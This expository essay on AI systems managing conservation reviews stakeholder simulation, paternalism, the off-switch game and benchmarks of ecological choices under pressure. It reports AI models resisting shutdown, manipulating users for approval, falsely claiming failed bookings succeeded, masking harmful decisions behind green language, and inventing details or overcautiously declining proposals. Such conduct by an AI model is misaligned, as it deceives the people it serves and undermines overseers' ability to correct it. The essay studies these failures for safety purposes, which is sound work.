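Before asking real communities for feedback, Silvestro and colleagues want to test the program on simulated ones. Language models would play people such as local officials and community representatives and respond to draft plans. The tests would show which kind of feedback the program handles best, how much feedback it takes to change a plan, and what happens when the answers conflict. Testing this way is meant to avoid tiring people with requests while engineers are still fixing the software. Silvestro and colleagues insist that the simulations are only for calibration, "never as a substitute for genuine stakeholder engagement".

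*Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025) describes a similar tool, a prototype in which language models represent institutions that influence land use. Users can take on different roles to see a problem from several perspectives.

Research on simulated people supports the warning. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), models given demographic profiles can reproduce some average survey results, but they also misrepresent groups and understate the differences within them. One earlier study found that simulated partisans drifted towards the model's own position during debates, whatever role they had been given. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training data from Western, rich and democratic countries. It also warns that people who help design such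 agents may come to trust them too much.

Nobody appears to have measured directly how well language models represent Indigenous communities' views on conservation. Silvestro and colleagues say that training data severely under-represent or erase Indigenous knowledge, citing *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence* (Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues, 2025), a review that also identifies gaps in the research. *Beyond WEIRD* compared human and simulated answers to questions about sustainability and other policies in the United States and two non-Western countries, including Saudi Arabia, because earlier studies had largely neglected non-Western countries. But even a good match with a national survey would reveal little about how well a model represents a forest community of 300 people. To check a simulation of that community, researchers would have to ask its members, which the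 simulation was meant to postpone.

Poor simulations could also mislead engineers who use them only for calibration. If the simulated herders all think alike, the engineers will assume a few answers are enough and consult too few real herders. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. This conflicts with the aim of not burdening communities until the software is ready, but briefly asking them for permission and for corrections to the simulated roles would be a small burden. *Justice After Identity* (2026) accepts that policymakers might use such role-play to anticipate objections. It adds that people have political standing as well as opinions, so those affected must be able to correct a model's account of them and take part in the institutions that act on it.

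### Results of planning with real people

Planners have combined software with public participation for decades. In 2004, Australia rezoned the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park and raised the share closed to fishing from less than 5% to about a third. Planners used Marxan software to find options that met targets for each type of habitat, then changed the boundaries by hand in response to more than 31,000 public submissions. Within two years, Garry Russ and colleagues found significantly more of the main target fish in the new closed zones than at fished sites, along more than 1,000 km of reef. The government paid more than A$200 million to fishers and related businesses, many times its first estimate. The fish recovered because fishing stopped, so their recovery doesn't show that public participation helped them directly, though it may have helped the plan survive.

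California provides a better comparison because it tried both approaches. Scientists drafted the first maps for a network of marine reserves with little public involvement, and the state abandoned the effort in 2002 after an angry reaction. A second attempt, with regional working groups, stopped for lack of money and staff. In a third attempt, which began in 2004, fishers, divers and conservationists drew their own proposals using software that checked them against scientific guidelines. The state completed a network of 124 protected areas covering about 16% of its waters. Private foundations paid for much of the third attempt, so participation may not fully explain its success. The process was also not equally open to everyone. In 2010, tribes on the north coast protested that the plans threatened their traditional gathering, and the state later wrote exemptions for them.

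Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen residents to hear evidence and make recommendations. Less is known about their effects on nature, including whether they help species recover. Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss had 99 members and made 159 recommendations in 2023, including a referendum on protecting biodiversity in the constitution. A parallel assembly of 35 children aged 7 to 17 included some of the people who will live with the results the longest. Random selection reduces elite capture because the most outspoken people can't simply volunteer, but a national sample will include few people from any one valley.

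*Reviewing the science on 50 years of conservation* says that inclusive decision-making is widely accepted in science and policy as a basis for effective conservation, and the reviews by Dawson and colleagues support this on average. None of this evidence tests whether a learned reward would improve on a good workshop. Silvestro and colleagues want to use their method alongside established programmes such as Important Plant Areas, which has identified more than 2,000 priority sites in nearly 40 countries. This would allow a fair trial in which some districts used the usual workshops and similar districts added CAPTAIN's feedback to theirs. Researchers could then compare how the least satisfied group in each district judged the plan, whether people still followed it five years later, and what had happened to the species.

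## Paternalism and when the steward should defer

A steward that has listened to people must still decide what to do when it predicts that they are about to make a mistake. For example, a village may want to keep fishing a lagoon even though every survey shows the stock collapsing. The steward could close the lagoon anyway, or it could defer, which means leaving the decision to someone else or stopping when told to. The right choice depends on who would benefit from the closure, how likely each side is to be wrong, and what happens while they talk.

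### Whose good is the ban for?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, only because one believes it will make the person better off or otherwise promote their good.

If a ministry closes the lagoon for five years because the fishers will earn more once the stock recovers, and the fishers have not agreed, the closure is paternalist. Evicting a village so that elephants can cross the valley fails the third condition, because it is not done for the villagers' sake. The eviction may well be worse than the closure, but it needs a different defence. John Stuart Mill, quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is "not a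 sufficient warrant". His principle rules out the lagoon closure unless it protects somebody else. It does not necessarily permit the eviction, since people who live in a valley may be harming nobody. An eviction also has to pass the tests of rights, necessity and consent that the Ogiek case raised.

Real fishing bans usually mix these reasons. When one boat takes a fish, the other boats can't catch it, so a limit partly protects each fisher from the rest. Fishers who vote for a limit on condition that everyone obeys it have also consented to it. A ban remains paternalist toward fishers who understand all this and still want to fish.

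The owners of an AI steward can find out which reason a plan depends on by removing terms from the steward's objective. Suppose the closure scores 3 for the lagoon's rare species and 4 for the fishers' later income, and loses 5 for their income now. The total is 2, so the steward recommends it. Without the 4, the total is −2, so the closure depends on the steward's view of what is good for the fishers. Now suppose the eviction scores 8 for the elephants and loses 5 for the villagers. That sum includes no benefit to the villagers. If an official told them the move was for their own good because the new site has a clinic, the official would be giving a reason that played no part in the decision.

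### When paternalism can be justified

Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and a hard paternalist might stop him even if he does. A soft paternalist could support closing the lagoon for a few weeks while someone shows the fishers the surveys, and would then accept their decision.

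The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If the fishers want their children to fish the lagoon, and the present catch would make that impossible, a "weak" paternalist may intervene because the fishers are defeating their own aim. If they would rather spend the money now to send their children to school in the city, only a "strong" paternalist would stop them, on the grounds that they want the wrong thing. A steward may know far more than the fishers about how fast the stock breeds, which is a reason to listen to it about means, but this knowledge is not evidence that it knows what they should want.

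Mill himself would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end their freedom to choose. A similar argument supports closing the lagoon when the alternative is a collapse that would end fishing for good. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill, one from consequences and one from the value of free choice. He concludes that the first can support only a presumption against interference, and that even the second allows some interference. He also considers interference that people would agree to if they were well informed. A steward's owners can find out whether the fishers would agree by asking them, in a good year, to set the stock level at which the lagoon should close. If they agree on a level, a closure under that rule would have their consent and so would not be paternalist.

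Gentler methods raise the same issue. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that officials can "nudge" people towards their own goals by changing how choices are presented, for instance by making a pension plan the default. They add that some arrangement is unavoidable, as when a steward offers a village three maps and has to put one first. But a nudge in their sense serves the chooser's own goals, and a steward that puts the map with the elephant reserve first to help the elephants is steering the villagers towards a different goal. Showing the maps in random order would reduce the influence of the order.

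### Changing what people want

Human officials can be paternalistic too, but an optimiser adds a further danger because it can raise its score by making people easier to please. Suppose a reserve has closed half of a community's pasture, and the steward is rewarded for the herders' satisfaction, which they report each year on a scale from 0 to 10. The steward can do nothing, reopen the pasture, or run a campaign of films and school lessons that present herding as backward.

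| Option | First year | Each of the next four years | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Reopen the pasture | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Run the campaign | 2 | 8 | 34 |

The campaign scores highest, although the herders would have hated the idea at the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, a program can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 by his original preferences, but every later step scores +100 by his new ones, so whenever there are more than two steps, the best-scoring policy is to influence him.

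Scoring everything by people's original preferences does not solve the problem. If herders came to enjoy paid ranger work, the steward would still try to spare them from it, and if somebody had already manipulated them, the steward would preserve the result. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Each either rewarded influence that people would not want or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing. A shorter planning horizon can weaken some incentives to influence people, but it can also create others, and a steward that planned only two years ahead would not plant slow-growing trees such as oaks.

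Experiments suggest that the danger is more than theoretical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward this. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. Further safety training and filtering helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others. Similarly, a steward trained on applause at village meetings could learn not to mention failures, such as a fallen fence.

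Those users were simulated and the model is now old, so the experiment is better evidence of the incentive than of how often current systems would act on it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied real people and found that talking with any of three language-model systems shifted their reported priorities towards personal concerns, although nobody had mentioned values. The shift was strongest immediately after the conversation and had receded by the next task. Even a brief shift could affect residents' answers if a chatbot explains a reserve to them and then immediately asks what they care about. An agency could ask before the conversation and again a week later, and have someone other than the steward collect the answers.

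### One map for every place

A steward can also override people without ever trying to influence them, by ranking their land from far away. In *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, Wyborn and Evans (2021) found more than 150 papers since 2000 that mapped or ranked places for conservation worldwide. They accept that the early maps transformed conservation and raised a lot of money, and that maps of forest loss can help where government figures are unreliable. But few national strategies use the global priority maps, and actual spending often differs greatly from the priorities they show.

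Wyborn and Evans also argue that global maps misrepresent places. A world map needs the same kind of data everywhere, so its makers leave out whatever they cannot map as numbers, including much Indigenous and local knowledge. The data they do include are skewed toward the species and regions that researchers have studied most. The map looks neutral, but people at a few Western institutions have chosen what matters and, in effect, where people belong. Wyborn and Evans would rather build the global picture from local studies. They point to the Global Atlas of Environmental Justice, which assembles local knowledge of environmental conflicts into a world database.

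Automation could make this worse, because a map gives every square a colour whether the data behind it is three records or three thousand. A single steward also repeats the same mistake wherever similar conditions occur, while separate local planners tend to make different ones. If the steward mistook savannah for damaged forest, it would recommend planting trees on every savannah it managed.

Planners replied that local and global work need each other. Chaplin-Kramer, Brauman and colleagues, in *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales*, agree that effective and fair conservation must have local roots, but call the choice between local and global work a false dichotomy. Silvestro and colleagues add that local projects may lack the money to resist damaging industries, favour accessible places over the most threatened ones, or struggle where war or displacement has broken up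 a community's institutions.

Their case is clearest when districts have species in common. Suppose three districts each have two sites and can protect only one. The first site has the same ten species in every district, and the second has seven that live nowhere else. Each district, looking only at its own list, picks the first site, so together they protect ten species. If two of them switched, they would protect 10 + 7 + 7 = 24, but no district can tell this from its own data. If one of the second sites is also a burial ground, the species data won't show it.

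In Mongabay's *What's in a name* (2019), Watson defends maps of wilderness and warns that wild places are lost once the first road or chainsaw arrives. Sheil replies that planners who leave out local views behave like "global emperors", and that the resentment they cause makes conservation harder. Watson may be right about the threat, but its urgency does not settle who should decide. A steward could show each district what its choice would add to the national total and then let the district decide.

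### The off-switch game

Such a steward would need a reason to accept the answer. A program that is certain of its objective has an incentive to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the objective can remove this incentive. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

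Suppose a steward plans to burn a heath. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the burn is worth +10 to the people the steward serves and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Not burning is worth 0.

- burning without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- asking a judge who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The judge stops the burn in exactly the cases where it would do harm, so the steward does better by its own standard when it asks. Now let the judge be wrong with probability e, whether the burn is good or bad. Asking is worth

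0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which beats 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The 0.4 is also the steward's own chance of being wrong if it burns. With these equal stakes the rule is general: a steward that favours the burn should ask whenever the judge is less likely to be mistaken than it is.

Overconfidence makes a steward stop asking. If it believes with probability 0.95 that the burn is good, it will ask only a judge who errs less than one time in twenty. If the data support only 0.6 and the judge errs one time in five, the steward will burn without asking, for an expected value of 2, when asking would have given 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The example is fair, but colonial officials often described the people they governed as children, and a steward with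 a low opinion of villagers' judgement would likewise calculate that it should not let them switch it off.

### Later results on deference

Later research has made the original result look more fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human sometimes errs, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. That uncertainty may not be enough. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that some agents do not value information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse to ask because the answer could mislead it, so a steward built to be very cautious about extinction might be less willing to consult anyone.

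Neth also notes that the robot may mishear. Suppose residents misjudge a burn 10% of the time and the steward's translation software reverses their answer 15% of the time. The steward then receives a wrong answer with probability 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.22, which lowers the value of asking from 5 to 3.8. Improving the translation would raise that value more than informing the residents better.

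The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI can do best by sometimes not asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. Their example concerns deleting computer files, but the same numbers fit a burn. Elders know whether wallabies are on the heath, and the steward knows from its sensors whether the fire would be gentle or hot. The four combinations are equally likely.

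| | Gentle fire | Hot fire |
|---|---|---|
| Wallabies present | +3 | −5 |
| Wallabies absent | −1 | +5 |

If the steward always asks but does not mention the heat, the elders do best to refuse when wallabies are present and agree when they are absent, and the average is 1. If the steward burns without asking whenever the fire would be gentle, the average rises to 1.75. If it asks and tells the elders how hot the fire would be, they can approve the two good cases and refuse the rest, and the average is 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without any loss. They also show that a little communication can make an AI defer less, so a one-line summary may not be enough. The steward should therefore be built to explain its evidence fully before it asks.

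In all these games, the AI and the human want the same thing. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers the case where they may not. Normally, if you trust an expert's beliefs, you should also be willing to let the expert decide, but this doesn't follow when the expert may have different values. Even if a steward is the best available forecaster of fish stocks, it could be a mistake to let it decide whether to close the lagoon.

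### Who is the judge?

The off-switch game has one human, but a steward managing a heath may have to consult graziers, elders, a fire service and a ministry. Asking more people can help if they want the same thing and make independent mistakes. If three people are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which raises the value of asking from 5 to 5.72. The gain disappears if all three rely on the same faulty briefing from the steward.

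If each of five such judges has a veto instead, a good burn passes only when all five approve, which happens 59% of the time, and asking is worth about 3.5. With eleven judges, asking is worth less than burning without asking. An agency that gives every interested organisation a veto will therefore approve very little. People whose homes or rights are at risk should still have one, because it protects them from the others as well as from errors.

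When people want different things, there may be no single correct value for a judge to find. A burn can be worth +10 to graziers and −10 to beekeepers, and both groups are right about their own interests. It makes more sense to divide authority by subject. Residents could decide about access and sacred places, the fire service could stop any burn that threatens houses, and an elected body could settle the rest. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a similar division of knowledge, in which only the human knows her values and only the AI knows how good its proposal is.

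### When an answer comes too late

Asking takes time, which the results above do not account for. Suppose a disease may be killing a frog species. With probability 0.6 treatment is needed and is worth +10, and otherwise the chemicals do harm worth −10. The steward can ask a judge who is always right, but with probability d the answer comes after the last frog has died. If a missed rescue counts as zero, asking has an expected value of 6 × (1 − d). Treating at once has an expected value of 2, so asking is better when d is below two thirds.

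An extinction should score below zero, though. If losing the species scores −10, asking is worth 6 − 12d, and the limit falls to one third. A steward built on the game's convention that stopping scores zero will therefore wait too long.

It would be better for people to agree beforehand on a few holding measures that the steward may take alone in an emergency, such as taking twenty frogs into care or closing a lagoon for a month. Giving it general permission to act alone in emergencies would also solve this problem, but would give it a reason to classify too many situations as emergencies. Like stopping the person at Mill's bridge, a holding measure keeps the choice open and so preserves the quasi-option value of waiting. Each measure needs an expiry date that the steward cannot extend, because officials find it easy to renew a temporary ban.

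### Should a steward leave nature alone?

Some conservationists would like a steward to respect the independence of nature as well as of people. In 2017 the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis proposed a "wildness creator", a deep-learning system that would look after a wild place without direct human intervention. Many such places already depend on people who weed, reseed and kill invasive animals. They hoped a machine could take over this work and develop its own ways of protecting natural processes from human influence. Their proposal was a thought experiment. The closest systems today are still planners such as CAPTAIN, which choose land on a map.

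Philosophers had already asked whether managed nature can be wild. Robert Elliot argued in 1982 that a restored landscape resembles a forged painting, because part of nature's value lies in its origin, which no copy can reproduce. In 1992, Eric Katz called restored nature an artefact and restoration a form of domination. *Recognizing the Autonomy of Nature* (2005), a collection edited by Thomas Heyd, explores the idea that people should respect the independence of natural processes. On Katz's view, the wildness creator could not create wildness, because people would have built it and chosen its purpose. Defenders of the wildness creator can answer that a place full of imported weeds is also shaped by human influence, and that a machine that removes them at least restores some independence.

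Managing a forest for its own good is paternalism only by analogy, because a forest makes no choices. The practical danger is that a program that counts signs of people as damage will score best by keeping people out. Yet people shaped many of the landscapes that visitors call wild, including much of northern Australia, through thousands of years of deliberate burning.

The analogy is closer for individual animals, which do have preferences and often suffer badly. A cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of a female's young survive to breed. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment among wild animals. In 2019 he and Zach Groff corrected an error in that argument and found the balance much less certain. Whatever the balance, an animal dying of mange is in a bad state, and few people think a vet who treats it violates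 its autonomy.

People already intervene in nature on a large scale when it benefits them. European governments eliminated fox rabies from most of western Europe by dropping vaccine baits. They did this mainly to protect people and livestock, but it also spared many foxes a terrible death. Supporters of intervention ask why the foxes' own interests would not have been reason enough.

The case against intervening in wild animals' lives is partly that the steward may not know what its actions will cause. If wolves kill 20 deer a year, a steward that removed the wolves might cause the herd to outgrow its food and 40 deer to starve. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka add a political argument by comparing wild animals to sovereign peoples, whose communities outsiders should not take over even with kind intentions, though limited help may be acceptable. The comparison works better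 for wolves than for cod larvae, which have hardly any community life to protect.

Animals cannot approve or refuse a plan, so a steward has nobody to defer to in the way the robot in the off-switch game defers to a human. Vaccination seems a good candidate for a cautious start because its effects are fairly well understood and managers can stop it, whereas ending predation is a very poor candidate.

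### The Warddeken rangers

In the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in West Arnhem, the people who own the land also direct the AI. The rangers' *Mayh* ("animal") programme examines how land management affects the species they monitor. Warddeken Land Management, Charles Darwin University and Australia's national science agency studied what happened when the rangers began using MegaDetector to sort their camera-trap pictures.

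Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026), which carries the university's account, reports that the partners first consulted extensively about how to use the model and what safeguards it needed. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, says it is important to talk to the elders "so we use technology the right way on Country". Although the rangers no longer had to review most of the pictures, the average time people spent processing data fell only from 52.6 to 41.8 hours a fortnight, about a fifth. The rangers still identified species and verified results, and used some of the time saved to document language, make videos and run workshops.

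Cara Penton, an ecologist who works with the rangers, explains that they call data "strong" when people have taken part in collecting and checking it. By that standard, some of the remaining 41.8 hours are part of the purpose. A manager who wanted only speed would try to cut them too, and an outsider who rewarded the program for saving labour would remove something the community valued. Penton adds that it is up to the rangers how they use the data in decisions about their land.

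Although the software came from outside, the rangers chose the animals, the safeguards and how the results were used, so their authority does not depend on having built it. Mongabay's commentary *AI-centered conservation efforts can only be ethical if Indigenous people help lead* (2026) calls for the same kind of control, including over data and over whether traditional knowledge enters an AI system at all. It cites a sea-ice forecasting service that Alaska Natives lead.

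The evidence is limited because the organisations that ran the project also studied it, and the figures measure workload, not whether any animal became more common. MegaDetector also has very little power, since it sorts pictures and makes no recommendations. The rangers have not yet had to overrule a system that tells them where to burn while a funder checks whether they follow its advice.

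## How language models decide ecological cases under pressure

Language models take instructions in plain English, so the builders of an AI steward could write much of what they want into its prompt, such as saving the petrel, evicting nobody, and asking the elders before burning land. They still wouldn't know what the model would do if its operator also gave it a quota. Several recent studies test whether general-purpose models act on the ecological values they state.

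### What models state

Most models express fairly pro-environmental attitudes when surveyed. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 questions from a German government survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both emotional concern and beliefs about the environment, and four scored below on both. The gap was modest, with 22 of the models within one standard deviation of the human average. In further tests of three models, answers also shifted with the role the researchers gave the model and with who the user claimed to be. An AI steward might therefore give different advice to a mining executive and a charity worker.

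Choice experiments are another way to elicit values. People pick between options such as a cheap plan with less forest and a more expensive one with more, and economists work out what price the choices imply. Jaung's *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* summarises a study accepted by *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*. The study gave three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, choices from earlier experiments in 21 countries. The models' choices implied higher prices for nature than people's did, and the gap was largest in Western countries. Jaung warns that strict protection based on such values could hurt small-scale fishers and people who depend on forests.

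These models are now old. A high implied price also need not mean that a model values nature highly, since it can come from giving little weight to money. Suppose a model's choices fit a score of 0.6 for an extra block of forest and −0.02 for each euro of cost. The implied price of the forest is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 euros. If another model gives the forest the same score but each euro only half as much weight, the price doubles to 60 euros. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that models' implied prices were generally above human ones in travel choices too, so some of Jaung's gap may be a general tendency to overpay. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in finance, where models said they were more willing than human investors to give up returns for environmental and social goals.

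Language models' stated values are a weak guide to their choices, though the two studies cited here were not about ecology. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with the actions they chose in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The correlation was about 0.3, compared with 0.4 for people. Asking a model to reason first may not fix this, because *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* found that the gap between stated values and actions persisted even with explicit reasoning.

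### Six levels of pressure

*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) reports the most direct ecological test. Each scenario poses an operational decision with at least one option that is good for everyone and at least one that does harm for a short-term gain. The model is given the same 40 scenarios at six levels of pressure, and the results count only the 22 in which the harm is irreversible. It must choose almost at once, within 16 tokens (word fragments).

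The base model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open 30-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Northen and Wang trained three further versions of it on texts about how human welfare, living systems and AI's own capabilities depend on one another. The table gives the share of the 22 scenarios in which each version chose the irreversible harm.

| Pressure | Base model | Lightest training | Middle | Heaviest |
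|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Performance target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One metric is all that counts | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat of decommissioning | 14% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 64% | 0% | 4.5% | 23% |
| Maximal pressure | 77% | 4.5% | 18% | 32% |
| Summary score | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.086 |

The threat of decommissioning made little difference to the base model, which chose harm in three scenarios instead of two. The instruction to ignore side effects raised the number to 14. Most of the increase in harmful choices therefore seems to come from obeying an operator rather than trying to avoid shutdown.

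The summary score is the area under the curve that joins the six rates, divided by the curve's width. This amounts to an average in which the first and last levels count half:

(0/2 + 0 + 0.091 + 0.136 + 0.636 + 0.773/2) / 5 = 0.250

A score of 0 means the model never chose the irreversible harm, and 1 means it always did. The score does not show at which pressure levels a model chooses harm. A model that did so in a quarter of cases at every level, even with neutral wording, would also score 0.250, but it would be a much worse steward in ordinary conditions than one that chose harm only under pressure.

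Northen and Wang also scored 21 deployed models, which could reason freely before answering. The scores ran from 0.000 to 0.927, and the seven best models scored 0.232 or lower. Northen and Wang conclude that most of the models state high concern but choose harm under pressure. The evidence that most state high concern is thin, because ten of the 21 gave no usable rating of their own concern. Of the other eleven, six showed a gap between their rating and their behaviour.

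Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, got a perfect score of 0.000 on the 22 scenarios. Northen and Wang used Claude models to help write the scenarios, and they warn that this may have favoured models from the same family. Twenty-two scenarios are also too few to rule out occasional harm. A model that did harm in one in ten similar cases would still get a perfect score on 22 independent cases about 10% of the time.

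### Training and instructions

The most heavily trained of Northen and Wang's three models was the least robust, though they had expected it to be the most robust. Its adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts, had four times the capacity of the others, and its training put extra emphasis on the words that mattered to each decision and included stories of recovery after harm. At maximal pressure it chose harm in seven scenarios, while the most lightly trained model did so in one. The overall order was the same when the models could write out their reasoning, though in that test about half the answers gave no clear choice within the length limit and the researchers had to force one. They suspect that heavy training made the model fragile but have not shown why. The amount of ecological training a developer reports is therefore poor evidence of how a steward will behave.

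Writing out its reasoning did not help the base model either. Its score rose from 0.250 to 0.409, and at maximal pressure it chose harm in 91% of the scenarios.

Northen and Wang produced the largest change with a single instruction, which told the models to open every answer with warm language about sustainability but base the decision on the near-term business number. The base model's score rose from 0.250 to 0.973, and it chose harm in 91% of the scenarios even with neutral wording. The opening lines of its answers would have shown nothing wrong. The lightest trained version's score rose only from 0.004 to 0.068, while the heaviest's rose to 0.595.

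Resistance of this kind is welcome when an operator wants to drain a wetland to meet a quarterly target, but it would be less welcome if rangers told a steward to burn a heath and it refused because fire destroys living things. Northen and Wang included 16 cases in which going ahead was right, such as controlling crop pests, and every version went ahead in all of them. This rules out blanket refusal, but it doesn't show whether the trained models would accept correction from people who know the land better.

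### When nobody names the harm

The scenarios described so far state the harm, but a steward would more often have to notice it. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, wrote 47 development proposals and asked a model, acting as a risk analyst at a lender, to approve or decline them. Twenty-seven would do serious ecological damage for a modest gain, but the proposals describe only what a visitor would see. For instance, they describe peat as black spongy ground that shakes underfoot.

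Without pressure, the base model, this time Qwen3.6-27B, declined 99% of the damaging proposals, so it could recognise the harm. When the researchers told it that its only metric was the volume of financing approved and that it would be decommissioned if it missed its target, it declined 16%. In one memo it identified a probable coral bank and then called the concern "irrelevant to our current operational mandate". A version with the extra training declined 74% without pressure and 72% with it. When both models were also instructed to sound green, the base model declined 4% and the version with extra training declined 53%.

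The training made the model worse in two ways. Reviewers flagged invented details, such as species names and consultations that never happened, in about a quarter of the trained model's answers, compared with a sixth of the base model's. On proposals that deserved approval, with or without conditions, they also found the trained model too cautious roughly three times as often as the base model. An AI steward that invents species to justify a refusal would soon lose the trust of the people it advises.

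### How much weight the scores can bear

Each score on the pressure test comes from a single run. When Northen and Wang repeated the test on the base model with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the score fell from 0.250 to 0.196. That shift is about two thirds of the spread among the three trained versions. They ran those three on the same software, so their ranking may be real, but it is based on a few scenarios.

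Results also depend on the form of the question. In a second test, models divided a quota between a harmful source and a harmless one. The extra training cut Llama-3.3-70B's harmful decisions from 70 in 300 to none. Light training had lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score on the pressure test to 0.004, and a builder who saw only that result would have thought the model nearly safe, but its harmful decisions in the second test fell only from 109 to 85.

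Northen and Wang work at Bioaligned Labs, which builds the trained models. They publish those models and the scoring code, but keep nearly all the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. This is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the answers scored as correct really are. In a control on a smaller model, similar training without the ecology did not help, which suggests that the content of the texts matters. The lending test had no such control.

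For a steward, the main weakness is that most scenarios include an option that is good for everyone, so a model can get a perfect score without choosing between people and a species. Northen and Wang also wrote 64 scenarios in which helping one side harms another. At maximal pressure, the lightest version made the wrong choice in 37.5% of them and the heaviest in 51.6%, but the results do not yet show which side the models sacrificed. In one further case, children go hungry tonight unless the model draws on an ecologically damaging source. The four models with reported results fed the children at every level of pressure, before and after training. This is reassuring, but few people would dispute that choice, and the case does not test harder conflicts, such as whether herders should lose their pasture to a reserve.

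### Animals in the way

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models driving tractors in a simulated harvest would use extra fuel to avoid animals. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 extra units of fuel out of about 200. All nine models were able to use the controls, since they steered around rocks, which damage the tractor.

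The models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met when the prompt said that the crew's morality would be scored. Without that line, all eight models with usable results drove over at least 84%. Adding four bullet points about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%, even though the prompt still included the line about morality. The prompt for an AI that manages an ecosystem would contain far more operating detail, so one sentence about values could easily lose its effect.

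All nine models also drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property, though the models may also have seen some of the wild species as pests. An earlier study of what models say found that they were more willing to justify harm to farmed animals than to wild ones. An AI that learned to respect animals mainly as somebody's property would be badly suited to managing a nature reserve.

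A model can also cause harm by giving customers what they ask for. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on booking outings for users who never mentioned animal welfare. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time; the models avoided it between 19% and 64.7% of the time. The harmful outing was always the closest match to the request, so the low rates partly reflect the models following what the user asked for. When the prompt described a travel company that cares about animals, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, which suggests that the models could recognise the problem but mostly didn't act on it unprompted.

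Groups of models have trouble with shared resources too. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of fisheries, pastures and pollution, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes a 2026 version in which five agents could write binding rules for their fishery. The agents drafted laws that would save the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those laws down.

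### What a test for a steward would need

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a general safety benchmark, includes habitat encroachment and environmental decisions among its risks and notes that systematic testing for such risks is still limited. The owners of an AI steward would therefore have to build much of their own test, starting with cases where no option is good for everyone, such as whether to kill rats to protect petrels, or whether to close a lagoon and lose income this year. People disagree about the right answers, so the test should record what the model does and compare it with what the owners specified.

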